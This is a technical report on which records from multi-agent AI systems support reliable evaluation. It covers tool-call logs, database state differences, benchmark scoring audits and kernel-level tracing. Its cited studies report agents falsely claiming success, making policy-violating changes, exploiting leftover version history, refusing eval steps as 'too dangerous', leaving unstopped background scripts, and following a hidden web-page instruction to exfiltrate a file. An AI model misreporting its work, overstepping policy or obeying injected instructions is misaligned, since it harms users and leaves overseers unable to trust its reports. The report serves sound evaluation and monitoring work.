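# Logs and observational data from multi-agent AI systems: which records support reliable evaluation

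## Agents, runs and the records they leave

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that affect one another by sending messages, sharing memory, or acting on the same files, databases and accounts. A company might have one agent that processes new employees, another that opens their computer accounts and a third that sets up their pay, with work passing from one to the next. As it works, the system records the text that goes into and comes out of each model, commands to other software, messages between agents, and changes to database entries. Anyone who wants to know whether the system did its job, or why it failed, depends largely on these records, and no single kind covers everything that happened.

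An agent is a large language model that other software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools and act towards a goal. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce more text, in small units called tokens. The other software, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), builds the model's input, runs its tools and passes on its messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and scaffold together. The scaffold can greatly affect the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the same model solved 63.5% of 500 programming tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another.

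*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes several ways agents can work together. A central agent can split up a task and hand the pieces to specialists, the members of a swarm can talk freely, or each agent in a looser network can have a standing job of its own. The report's main warning is that agents that are safe individually can still fail as a group. In one example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent has no reason to doubt the figure and orders materials for 105,000 units, an order that would look sensible from its own records alone.

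This report defines a few terms because the literature uses them loosely. Anthropic, for example, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably. A run is one execution of the whole system, from when it receives a task until it ends. A record is one stored entry about one event or state, and a log is any stored collection of records. A transcript holds the ordered records of a single agent in a run. A trace holds the records of all the agents in the run, with identifiers that link them.

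### One step of an agent

A step begins when the scaffold assembles the input context, which is everything the model receives at that step: instructions, messages, retrieved memory, and the results of earlier tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model's server instructions, a list of available tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to and the current working directory, and then the user's request. The scaffold can save all of this word for word, but the saved copy differs slightly from what the model received because OpenAI's server adds its own system message and decides the order of the opening parts.

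The model then outputs either a message that ends the loop or a tool call, which is a request that outside software do something, such as print the contents of a file. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and the result later comes back with the same identifier. Many models also write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before they act. Codex receives a readable summary of this text and an encrypted version for OpenAI's server to decrypt, so Codex's logs on the user's machine contain the summary but not the reasoning itself.

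Next the scaffold runs the tool, which has an effect beyond the text, such as changing a file or moving money. This one event may leave several records. The scaffold can log the call it made, the outside service can log the request it received, and the event changes the environment state (the condition of the files, databases, accounts or simulated world on which the agents act). The scaffold then adds the result to the input context, and the model runs again.

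In a multi-agent system, the output may instead be a message to another agent. The scaffold can store the message's text, sender, recipient and time. An agent may also write information to persistent memory, which it can read back even after the information has left the input context. The stored entry then serves as a record, along with whatever it replaced if the software keeps old versions.

At each step, Codex adds to its input context and keeps everything from the previous one, so the latest context holds the whole history until the conversation passes a set length. Codex then compacts the conversation, because models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Someone who kept only the last input context of a long run has therefore lost the early steps.

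Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reduce all this to a compact form. They built a collection of 220 failed runs for research on failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Their record of step *t* is

o_t = (x_t, y_t, a(t), step_id_t, agent_id_t)

where x_t is the input, y_t the output, a(t) the agent that acted, and the last two entries are identifiers. To collect these records they placed a small program between the agents and the model's interface, which copied every request and response and left the agents' own code alone. Tool logs, where they exist, sit with the output. The earlier dataset that they compare theirs with kept the outputs and left out x_t.

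### Seven kinds of observational data

The Gradient Institute's report takes a wider view and lists seven kinds of data that one can observe in a multi-agent system.

| Kind of data | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Environment state | Resource levels and other conditions that change as the agents act |
| Action logs | Tool use, calls to other programs' interfaces (API calls), changes to files |
| Messages between agents | Content, timing and recipients |
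| Internal agent states | Memory, plans and reasoning traces, much of it readable text |
| Operational metrics | Response speed, number of API calls per step, length of back-and-forth exchanges |
| Progress and success measures | Milestones such as a submitted piece of code, and agents' answers to questions put to them mid-task |
| Model internals | Features inside the neural network that may explain a decision |

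These are records in different senses. Operational metrics are mostly counts computed from the other records. Reading model internals requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, which a customer who rents a model over the internet normally lacks. In 2025, Reid and colleagues themselves called the methods for reading internals largely underdeveloped. A question put to an agent mid-task becomes part of its input context, unless the investigator asks a copy, and so it can change what the agent does next.

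The list also has no separate entry for the input context, the x_t that Chen and colleagues captured, and it doesn't mention permissions, meaning what each agent had authority to do. Logging practice has some of the same gaps. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging tools capture an agent's own calls to models and tools well, but capture reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents much less consistently. The weak coverage of interactions is a problem for multi-agent systems, which are defined by those interactions.

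### What makes an evaluation reliable

A complete log can still be the wrong evidence. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats construct validity, the fit between a measurement and what it is meant to measure, as the basic requirement for any measuring system. Reid and colleagues describe a tempting mistake in multi-agent work, which is to measure coordination by counting the messages in which agents express agreement, even though agents can agree on a wrong plan.

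*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how much verdicts can differ when they are based on different records. The study ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop and scored each in several ways. One method compared the final database with an answer key. Another used an LLM judge (a language model that classifies or scores records), which read the transcript and returned pass or fail. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, but it agreed with the database comparison only 56.2% of the time.

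The strongest evidence came from 11 conversations in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a database change forbidden by company policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what Im gave it to read. A stronger judge passed six. When also given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that compared whether a database write occurred with whether the task called for one caught all 11 without a model. The sample is small, and the rule takes one of its two inputs from the benchmark's answer key, which a live service does not have. Still, the judge's consistency across repeat readings clearly did not indicate that its verdicts were correct.

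The database is not the right record for every claim either, because a record's validity depends on the claim it is used to evaluate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy on the same benchmark and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The test marked this as a failure, which is correct about whether the agent left the database as the answer key specifies but wrong about whether it served the customer well.

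Records can also help researchers find a bad measurement after the fact. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of hacking skill in which agents attempted 40 security challenges ten times each. Scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read a sample of transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway, so part of the low score reflected refusal rather than a lack of skill.

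A second requirement is that repeated runs agree. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their programming test ten times for each configuration, 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst runs of one configuration was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, as large as many improvements that developers announce. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because the hardware and the software that serves the model also introduce small differences. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

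Those were single agents. With several agents, each one's variation becomes part of the next one's input, so there is little reason to expect a narrower spread. Working every time is also harder than a single success rate suggests. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Averages over many tasks hide the spread on any one task, so *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of a single coding task in each configuration.

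The result must also hold outside the test, a property that measurement specialists call external validity. Reid and colleagues think one should not assume that an agent that acts greedily in a stylised bargaining game will also act greedily when two departments compete for a real budget. They list the usual ways in which a test is simpler than the real setting: fewer tools, tidier information, and shorter runs that end before the agents have adapted to one another. To correct for this, they propose multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor *n* to estimate the rate in deployment, with a larger *n* the less one trusts the simulation. With a factor of five, 2% becomes 10%. This is a rule of thumb, since the simulation gives no basis for choosing *n*, and it does not help with failures that never occurred in the simulation, because their estimated rate remains zero.

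### Observing and intervening, in simulation and in deployment

Observation means reading the records of a finished run. Intervention means changing something, such as cutting a communication channel, breaking a tool or adding a faulty agent to the group, and seeing what happens. Replay is a form of intervention that runs the system again from a recorded point, either unchanged or with one thing altered. Observation can establish that an agent lacked a message and that the run then failed, but finding out whether the message would have prevented the failure requires supplying it and running the system again.

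Chen and colleagues tested an automated investigator on their 220 failed runs. It named the correct failing step in 30.3% of cases when it read the full trace, and in 33.3% when it could also re-run the system from the suspected step to test its guess, a small gain of six runs. A replayed run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded without it, so a fair comparison needs several unchanged replays alongside the altered ones. An experimenter can instead leave the run alone and vary the records. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) gives a model different records of the same execution and asks it to find the origin of the failure.

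Interventions are easy to make in a simulation, where real agents act on an artificial environment. Because the investigators built the environment, they can read its full state and, if they reset it properly, start each run from the same conditions. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The agents must also match the ones that will be deployed, since a new tool or a reworded instruction can change how the whole group behaves.

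In a deployment, evaluators may not be able to see the full state or repeat a run. The bank's ledger belongs to the bank, customers do not return to make the same request under the same conditions, and completed payments are not reset for another run. Anthropic notes that monitoring a live system shows what real users do but lacks the known correct answers that a test has. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from testing to deployment in stages, from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then a limited pilot, then full deployment with monitoring, and investigating whenever one stage contradicts the one before. The extra human supervision that makes the pilot safe may also hide coordination problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

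### A refund paid twice

In this invented example, a system has three agents: a planner, a lookup agent that reads order records, and a payments agent that can issue refunds. Its task is to refund an $80 order once.

1. The planner asks the lookup agent for the order, and the lookup agent replies that the customer paid $80.
2. The planner asks the payments agent to refund $80.
3. The payments agent calls the refund tool. The call succeeds and the customer receives $80, but the reply times out before it reaches the agent.
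4. The planner, which has no confirmation, asks the payments agent again.
5. The payments agent's input context now lacks the first call. It calls the refund tool a second time, the call succeeds, and the customer has received $160.
6. The planner ends the run with a final report: "refund of $80 issued".

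## Records of the environment's state

When the refund run ends, the ledger shows that the customer received $160, while every report from the agents lists $80. Anyone with access to the ledger can find the error by looking up the order and adding the refunds, without reading transcripts. State records are attractive because they show the state the system was supposed to change and don't depend on an agent's description of it.

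### Snapshots, differences, streams and predicates

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. Evaluators usually take one before the run and one after it, and then compute what changed. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for 224 office tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They treat each service as a set of database tables and divide the difference into added, deleted and modified rows:

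Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

T stands for the contents of the tables, the backslash means "without", and pk is the primary key, an identifier that a row keeps when its other contents change. (Taken literally, the first two sets also contain the old and new versions of every modified row, so a program has to match rows by key to keep the sets apart.)

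In the refund example, Δ_add contains two rows of $80 each if the ledger stores each refund as a separate row. If the ledger keeps only a running total for each order, the difference is one modified row, from $0 to $160, which does not show whether the customer received two refunds of $80 or one of $160.

A stream of changes avoids this problem. The database records each change as it happens, with its time and order, so the stream has one entry for the refund at step 3 and another for the refund at step 5. The stream takes more storage than two snapshots, and someone must switch it on before the run.

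To judge a run from any of these records, an evaluator writes predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state. In Agent-Diff, by Pysklo and colleagues, a predicate specifies the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of matching rows. Without the expected number, a predicate can miss an error. After the faulty run, "a refund of $80 exists for this order" is true, as it would be after a correct run, but "the run added exactly one refund for this order" is false. Agent-Diff also fails any run that makes a change no predicate covers, except in fields it ignores, such as timestamps.

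A milestone is a condition that the evaluator checks during the run. If "exactly one refund of $80" becomes true at step 3 and false again at step 5, the evaluator can tell that an error occurred and that it happened at step 5. These checks are easy to run in *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps whose complete state the scoring program can read at every step.

Some progress trackers that look similar rely on the dialogue rather than on records of the environment's state. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) splits a customer's request into goals and, as the dialogue proceeds, uses it to mark each goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or a user error. A false confirmation from an agent could therefore count as a completed goal.

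Intermediate checks can also miss an error when they rely on values affected by it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 135 final checks for long computer tasks and found that 76 referred only to values from the run itself. Such a check can pass a run that is internally consistent but wrong. In the Gradient Institute's example of the misread bar chart, a check that the order quantity equals the forecast would pass because both are 105,000. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* fixes this by replacing the upstream values with known correct ones, so that the check compares the final output with the correct result.

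### τ-bench and scoring by end state

The best-known benchmark that scores agents by the state they leave behind is τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe it, the agent has database tools and a policy document, and a language model plays the customer. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each one, a person wrote the customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one correct final database, along with the changes that produce it. The agent may take any route through the conversation. The score for a run is

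r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know two amounts, so the messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". Either part can make the whole score zero.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If the agent makes *n* attempts and *c* succeed, the estimate is

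pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^4 is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21%. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, gives the same agent 100% at *k* = 4. Someone who can pick the best of four attempts cares about pass@k. A customer who calls once, and whose money moves each time, is better served by pass^k.

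Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each task:

| Model | Retail, single attempt | Retail, pass^4 | Airline, single attempt | Airline, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 31% | 48% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 46% | 40% | 18% |

In 2024 the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, managed about 61% in retail and 35% in airline on a single attempt.

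*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) extends the design by giving the customer tools too, so that in its telecom tasks the agent and the customer both change one shared state. This is closer to a multi-agent system than the original, though it tests only the agent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 runs from the τ²-Bench public leaderboard, by eight model families that include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In telecom, 3,608 of 4,050 runs succeeded, as did 3,134 of 4,029 in retail and 1,404 of 1,797 in airline.

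The other successor, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), adds a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents. The best models succeeded in about 25.5% of single attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that even with the necessary documents placed in the input, the best models reach only about 40%.

Scores from different versions of these benchmarks aren't comparable. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. On the other 26, the top agent in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* has an accuracy of 83.1%. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the latest release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks.

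### Audits of end-state scoring

A check on the final state can reject correct work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. They judged 15.3% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, either because the agent had done the task (10.7%) or because the task was broken (4.7%).

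The rate of wrong rejections varied with the kind of check. OSWorld, which checks the final state of a virtual computer, rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs. One of its tasks required the battery percentage of a machine with no battery data. WorkArena, which checks fields in business records, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, though a true error rate of one in ten would produce that result about 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit doesn't estimate how often the benchmarks accept invalid solutions.

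Other audits did find bad work that passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are intentionally impossible, and that an agent can pass them by merely dumping the entire database. *UTBoost* (2025) fixed the program that reads test results in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and found 64 faulty repairs that had passed in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

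These audits assume that the tools work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested that assumption on 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed that seven were defective. In MedAgentBench, a simulated system of patient records, an agent that tries to add a record receives a message that its request "executed successfully", but no code writes the record. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper but not to the agent. The grader for these tasks relies on the success message and the content of the request, so the published success rates of up to 71.33% measure whether the agent sent the right request. In a multi-agent version, a second agent that looked up the new record would not find it.

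Bellibatlu and colleagues also found a τ²-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled that check in the code. The researchers built 1,120 test sequences in which a line is suspended, given more data and then resumed. The benchmark gave all of them full marks, but failed all of them after the tool was repaired. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers this defect, so the experiment shows that the scoring can reward a fault, but not how often it does.

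An agent can also violate the policy and still reach the correct final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent might issue the right return without asking the customer to confirm it. Cao and colleagues call such cases "corrupt success" and found that they made up 27–78% of the successes in their runs, depending on the model and domain. Excluding them lowers pass^4 to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5 judged most of the violations, and a judge with the policy document was too strict in Im's study, so the size of the problem is less certain than its existence.

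### When an agent reports success and the state differs

Advani found that agents claimed completion in the final message of 616 of the 1,730 τ²-bench runs that the benchmark marked as failures. The share was 45% in airline and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the customer can check the result. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, but telecom is only one domain and its tasks also differ, so the comparison can't settle that. Advani classified the messages by word patterns, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

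In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so researchers can count these reports without interpreting prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% were marked "success". The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani excluded agent designs that always write "success".

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed the same mismatch outside a benchmark. They set up six agents with persistent memory, email, Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers worked with the agents for two weeks and tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases in detail.

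In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local email setup and claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. A snapshot of Ash's own machine would have supported the claim, because the remaining copy was on the provider's server.

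Another researcher objected that Ash had published names without consent. Ash removed the names from its memory files, offered a record of the changes, and said "the record is gone". The files had changed, but the current session's input context still held the whole conversation. In a third case, a researcher asked Ash to keep updating and monitoring a file. Ash started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!", but neither script had a stopping condition. The file itself would look fine, so an evaluator would have to list the running programs to find the problem.

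Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur and did not estimate their rates. Their cases show that evaluators always have to choose which parts of the environment's state to inspect, and that an evaluator who checks the wrong part can confirm a false report.

### What a state record leaves out

The two refund rows do not show who caused them. Both may carry the payments tool's login, whichever agent asked for the refund, and neither contains a reason. Agent-Diff gives each run a fresh environment so that the difference between its state before and after the run reflects only the agent under test. When three agents share an environment, the difference reflects the whole group's actions, and an investigator needs the tool-call records to assign a change to one agent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) adds that graders that compare these states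 show whether a run reached its goal, but not whether a failure came from the agent or the environment.

Different sequences of actions can also produce the same state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) treats this as a strength, since a fair test should accept every valid way to do a task. But it makes diagnosis harder, because the state doesn't show which sequence occurred. A ledger at $160 could equally have come from a retry after a timeout or from two agents that each handled the same request. A company would fix the first with a refund tool that ignores duplicates, and the second by dividing the work more clearly.

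Predicates check only what their writer thought of. If the payments agent had also changed the customer's address, a check on refunds would still pass. Comparing the whole database catches many of these unexpected changes. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state and overlooks unrelated changes, but this conflicts with the rule in Yao and colleagues' paper that the final database must be identical to the expected one. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise found that τ²-bench's airline code compares a fingerprint of the full database.

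Even a full comparison can miss a fault that both databases share. The τ²-bench tool for cancelling a flight doesn't make the seats available again. The expected database comes from running the reference solution through the same tool, so those seats are unavailable there too, and the two databases match.

Comparing two snapshots does not reveal changes that an agent made and reversed between them. For example, if an agent gives itself administrator rights, reads a payroll file and then removes the rights, the permissions table is identical in both snapshots. A log of changes would contain the grant and the removal, but not the reading of the file, which changed nothing. Accounting ledgers preserve reversals better than most databases because they record a correction as a new entry and keep the old one.

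### Reading state in simulation and in deployment

For simulations, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking the log of a mock mail server instead of asking the agent whether it sent an email. The log shows that a message went out, but not whether a real provider would have delivered it.

Agent-Diff's copies of commercial services have a similar limit. Pysklo and colleagues aim to match the real services only for the requests their tasks use, and they leave out internal effects such as notifications. That is reasonable for scoring those tasks, but an evaluator would need another source to learn whether a customer received two confusing notices.

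In a deployment, a company can take snapshots of its own databases, but it sees only what the interface returns from systems run by a bank, an email provider or a supplier. Other people also change the same data while the agents work, so the difference between two snapshots includes their changes as well as the agents'. A snapshot may also miss the final state, for example when a payment stays pending for two days.

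The company in the refund example could still catch the error with a separate program that retrieves all refunds on the order from the payment provider and compares their total with what the customer paid. Refunds should never exceed the payment, so the program could flag the $160 refunded on an $80 payment without knowing the correct refund in advance. It would not catch a single $80 refund on the wrong order.

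## Records of actions: tool calls, API calls and system events

If a multi-agent system issues a refund twice, an investigator needs records of actions to find out which agent sent the second refund and what reply that agent had received to the first. These records cover the tool calls that agents make, the API requests sent between programs, and the resulting processes, files and network connections on the computers involved.

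### The fields of a tool-call record

An entry that reads "refund tool: success" leaves most questions about the call open. A useful record has these fields:

| Field | Question it answers | Second refund, at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which agent made the call, and in which run? | The payments agent |
| Tool and version | Which software ran, and what description of it did the agent read? | The refund tool, as it stood that day |
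| Exact arguments | What did the agent ask for? | The order number and $80 |
| Raw result | What came back to the agent? | The provider's confirmation |
| Status | Did the call succeed, fail or end without a known outcome? | Success |
| Start and end time | In what order did calls happen, and did any overlap? | It began after the first call had timed out |
| Retry number | Is this a new action or a repeat? | A repeat of the call at step 3 |
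| Authority used | Whose permission allowed the call? | The payments agent's right to issue refunds, at the planner's request |

The status field needs at least three values. If the log allows only "success" and "failure", the scaffold will probably record the timeout at step 3 as a failure. Anyone who then adds up the successful refunds will get $80, the same wrong figure as in the planner's final report.

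The retry number is also easy to get wrong. The payments agent's input context at step 5 lacked the first call, so the agent would have labelled the second refund as new. The number has to come from software that keeps its records outside the agent's context, such as a scaffold that counts calls with the same order and amount.

Many logging tools store less than the exact arguments. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing tool that can keep a preview of the arguments and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the arguments change. Two matching hashes would show that both refund calls had the same arguments, without storing the customer's details. But if the order number was wrong and the preview cut it off, the investigator could not find the error from the log. The tool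 can also deliberately make a tool call time out or return nonsense, and it marks the record when it does. Researchers then know where the fault is and can check whether the log leads them to it.

The version field should cover the wording that agents read about a tool as well as the tool's code. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do after a timeout when they hold an idempotency key. A caller attaches this identifier to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the request arrives several times. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the text called an extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the text called it a "Candidate recovery key". Someone who had logged only the tool's name could not explain this difference.

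Wang and colleagues describe a system in which a shared gateway records each action and links it to the permission that one agent passed to another. In the refund system, such a record would show whether the payments agent was acting on the planner's request or on its own.

### Requested, executed and effective calls

An agent requests a call, outside software executes it, and the call is effective if it changes the environment's state as intended. At step 3, the call was requested, executed and effective, but the agent's record contains only the request and a timeout. There can be more or fewer requests than executions or effects. Some requests have no effect, like those to add a patient record in MedAgentBench, and if a network delivers a refund request twice, a single call can produce two refunds.

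Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents cope with this. The study built a sandbox of six simulated services, such as billing and email, and deliberately broke their replies. It graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of every effect, including those that the agent later undid. The tasks asked agents to perform each action exactly once. The six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated actions at these rates:

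| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service executed it and returned a false error | Server error | 8% |
| The service executed it after the agent had stopped waiting | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When a reply was lost, these models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. If the original request is still on its way, the check finds nothing and the agent sends a duplicate.

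Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out when the service accepts no idempotency keys and the delay has no known limit. Suppose a request times out at time t₀ and the service never executes it. An agent that always finishes its task within time *T* must send the request again by t₀ + *T*. Now suppose instead that the original takes effect at t₀ + δ, and that look-ups show new effects only after a lag of λ. If

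δ > *T* + λ

then everything the agent observes up to t₀ + *T* is the same in both cases, so it sends the request again and produces a duplicate. An evaluator who has only the agent's log can't tell the cases apart either, but can come back later and read the ledger.

When Li let every write accept an idempotency key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. An investigator can also use a shared key in the log to match two requests to one intended refund. Keys work only if the agent reuses the same one when it retries. In two cases an agent made up a new key for its retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate.

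In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Evaluators therefore have to count effects from the service's records. The agent's log is better evidence of what the agent requested and received.

### Capture inside the scaffold

Where the logging software sits determines which of the fields it can fill. Developers most often put it in the scaffold, where a wrapper (a piece of code around a function) or a callback (a function that the scaffold runs at set moments) can record each call. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that uses wrappers:

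1. At start-up, AgentTrace replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper of the same name.
2. When other code calls the function, the wrapper writes a "start" record with the function's name, a summary of the arguments, and identifiers for the run and the call.
3. The wrapper runs the original function.
4. If the function returns, the wrapper writes a "complete" record with the duration and a summary of the result. If the function fails, it writes an "error" record and passes the error on, so the agent behaves as it would have done without the logging.

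Because the start of each call is recorded separately, the log still contains the request if the computer crashes during a refund. AgentTrace uses operational records for function calls, cognitive records for prompts and reasoning, and contextual records for databases, websites and files. All three types share the same basic identifiers, so an investigator can follow a refund from the model's output to the web request that carried it.

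The scaffold is the easiest place to record which agent acted and for what purpose, because it already has the agent's name and current task. But AgentTrace (AlSayyad et al.) keeps summaries of arguments and results rather than the exact values. It also claims low overhead without reporting any measurements.

The larger weakness is that some code runs without a wrapper. A single tool call that runs a script can start a dozen other programs, and the scaffold records only the script. Software below the wrapper can also repeat a request automatically, as many programs that handle web requests do after a timeout. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A wrapper above the retry code would have recorded only one call when the service received several.

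### Capture at a gateway

A gateway is a program that relays requests from agents to their tools. Many agents now reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, so a gateway can read their calls in a common format.

In this exchange, the agent's software first sends a "tools/list" request, and the tool server replies with the name, description and input format of each tool. When the model chooses a tool, the software sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result. A gateway that saves all four messages has the exact arguments, the raw result and the tool description that the agent's software received. In the refund example, the gateway might also receive the provider's confirmation after the payments agent stopped waiting.

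This method works without changes to the agents. Li connected the same sandbox to three existing agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI) through an MCP server that forwarded these two kinds of request.

The gateway does not record everything an agent does. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, point out that agents also run commands, read files and fetch web pages with built-in tools that don't go through an MCP server. They also describe a tampered tool that does its normal job while copying the user's passwords to an attacker, so the messages at the gateway would look ordinary.

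If the planner and the payments agent share one login, a gateway also can't identify which of them made a call unless each request carries an agent identifier.

### Capture in the operating system

The kernel is the core of the operating system and sits below the level of tool and API calls. Programs go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network. Linux's eBPF feature runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, and investigators can use it to record events without changing the agent.

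*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to collect two streams of records. The first is the agent's conversation with the model, which AgentSight captures by attaching to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic and copying the text before encryption or after decryption. The second is the agent's actions, recorded when a process starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

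AgentSight then infers which model response led to which event by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the event. A second language model checks the combined trace for problems.

The monitoring added 3.4% to the running time when a coding agent studied a repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program. The average of the three is 2.9%, which the paper's summary reports as "less than 3%". *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured AgentSight on similar tasks and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. Both studies ran each task only a few times, so the differences between tasks may be partly chance.

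Zheng and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, which an ordinary log of tool calls would have shown just as well. In the third, a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events, and the agents for the user interface and for testing sometimes blocked each other because both needed the same locked files. A scaffold's log can miss file locks. None of the case studies measures how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response or raises a false alarm.

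AgentSight fails to link an agent to actions that happen much later. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that adds a malicious script to a computer's schedule. An hour later the scheduler runs the script, and AgentSight's filter leaves the event out because the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent. AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to each file the agent writes and to any process that opens the file. It traced the scheduled attack back to the original conversation with the model, but increased running time by up to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels spread to unrelated processes or fail to spread when they should.

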